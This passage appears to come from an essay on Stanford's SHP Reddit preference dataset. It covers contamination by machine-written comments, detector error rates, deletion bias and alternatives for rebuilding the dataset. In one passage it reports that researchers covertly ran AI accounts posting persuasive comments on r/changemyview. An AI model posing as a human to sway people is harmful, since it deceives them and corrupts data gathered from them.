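The first Reddit figure dates from before ChatGPT, when the site had very little machine-written text, so most of that 1.31% was probably human writing that the detector mislabelled. The increase of about 1.1 points is a better estimate of how much had changed. It could still be too low, because detectors miss edited text and text that a model wrote in a casual style. Models have also improved in the two years since.

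Machine-written comments are difficult to filter out while they remain rare. Suppose that 2.5% of comments are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of human comments. Out of 10,000 comments, it would correctly flag 225 and wrongly flag 195. Almost half of the comments a developer threw away would be written by humans, and those would tend to be formal and orderly.

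Problems in one community can also be hard to see in an average. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, to test whether the comments could change people's minds. This subreddit supplies 41,646 of SHP's pairs. A team collecting data there at the time would have recorded the AI comments as human-written, along with their upvotes.

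Some machine-written text would be useful, since reward models trained only on human comments can misjudge chatbot answers. But developers need to know which responses are machine-written. Otherwise, they may mistake a comparison between human and machine text for one between two people, and nobody can check whether voters preferred the content or the polish.

SHP mostly avoids machine-written comments because it uses only posts from before 2023. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so only the last few weeks of posts could contain many of them. That makes SHP hard to replace, even for a company with full access to Reddit.

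### Rebuilding SHP, or replacing it

A team that followed Stanford's steps today wouldn't get the same dataset, even with Reddit's permission. Newer posts have replaced older ones in the lists of top posts that Stanford started from, and Reddit's search may return different results. Some comments have disappeared, and people don't delete comments at random, because they have more reason to delete advice that turned out to be wrong or embarrassing than advice that worked.

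Old Pushshift files solve part of this problem because they preserve deleted text, but this is also the main objection to using them. Their scores may also differ from SHP's, because an archive records a comment's score at the time of copying and may miss later votes.

A successor to SHP could publish only the comment IDs, scores and times, without the text. Facts like these have little or no copyright protection in the United States, although Reddit's terms might still restrict their publication. Anyone with permission to use the API could then retrieve the comments, and deleted ones would drop out automatically. But the dataset would shrink over time. If 3% of comments disappeared each year, independently of each other, only 74% of pairs would still have both comments after five years. Two researchers who downloaded the dataset five years apart would therefore test their models on different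 sets of pairs.

A Stack Exchange dataset avoids most of these difficulties. Its licence lets researchers publish the full text, and the old dumps let others repeat the work exactly. But it would cover little recent software and leave out most of what people ask about on Reddit, such as baking and sick pets. For recent votes on those subjects, a developer has to make a deal with Reddit or collect new judgments directly from people.
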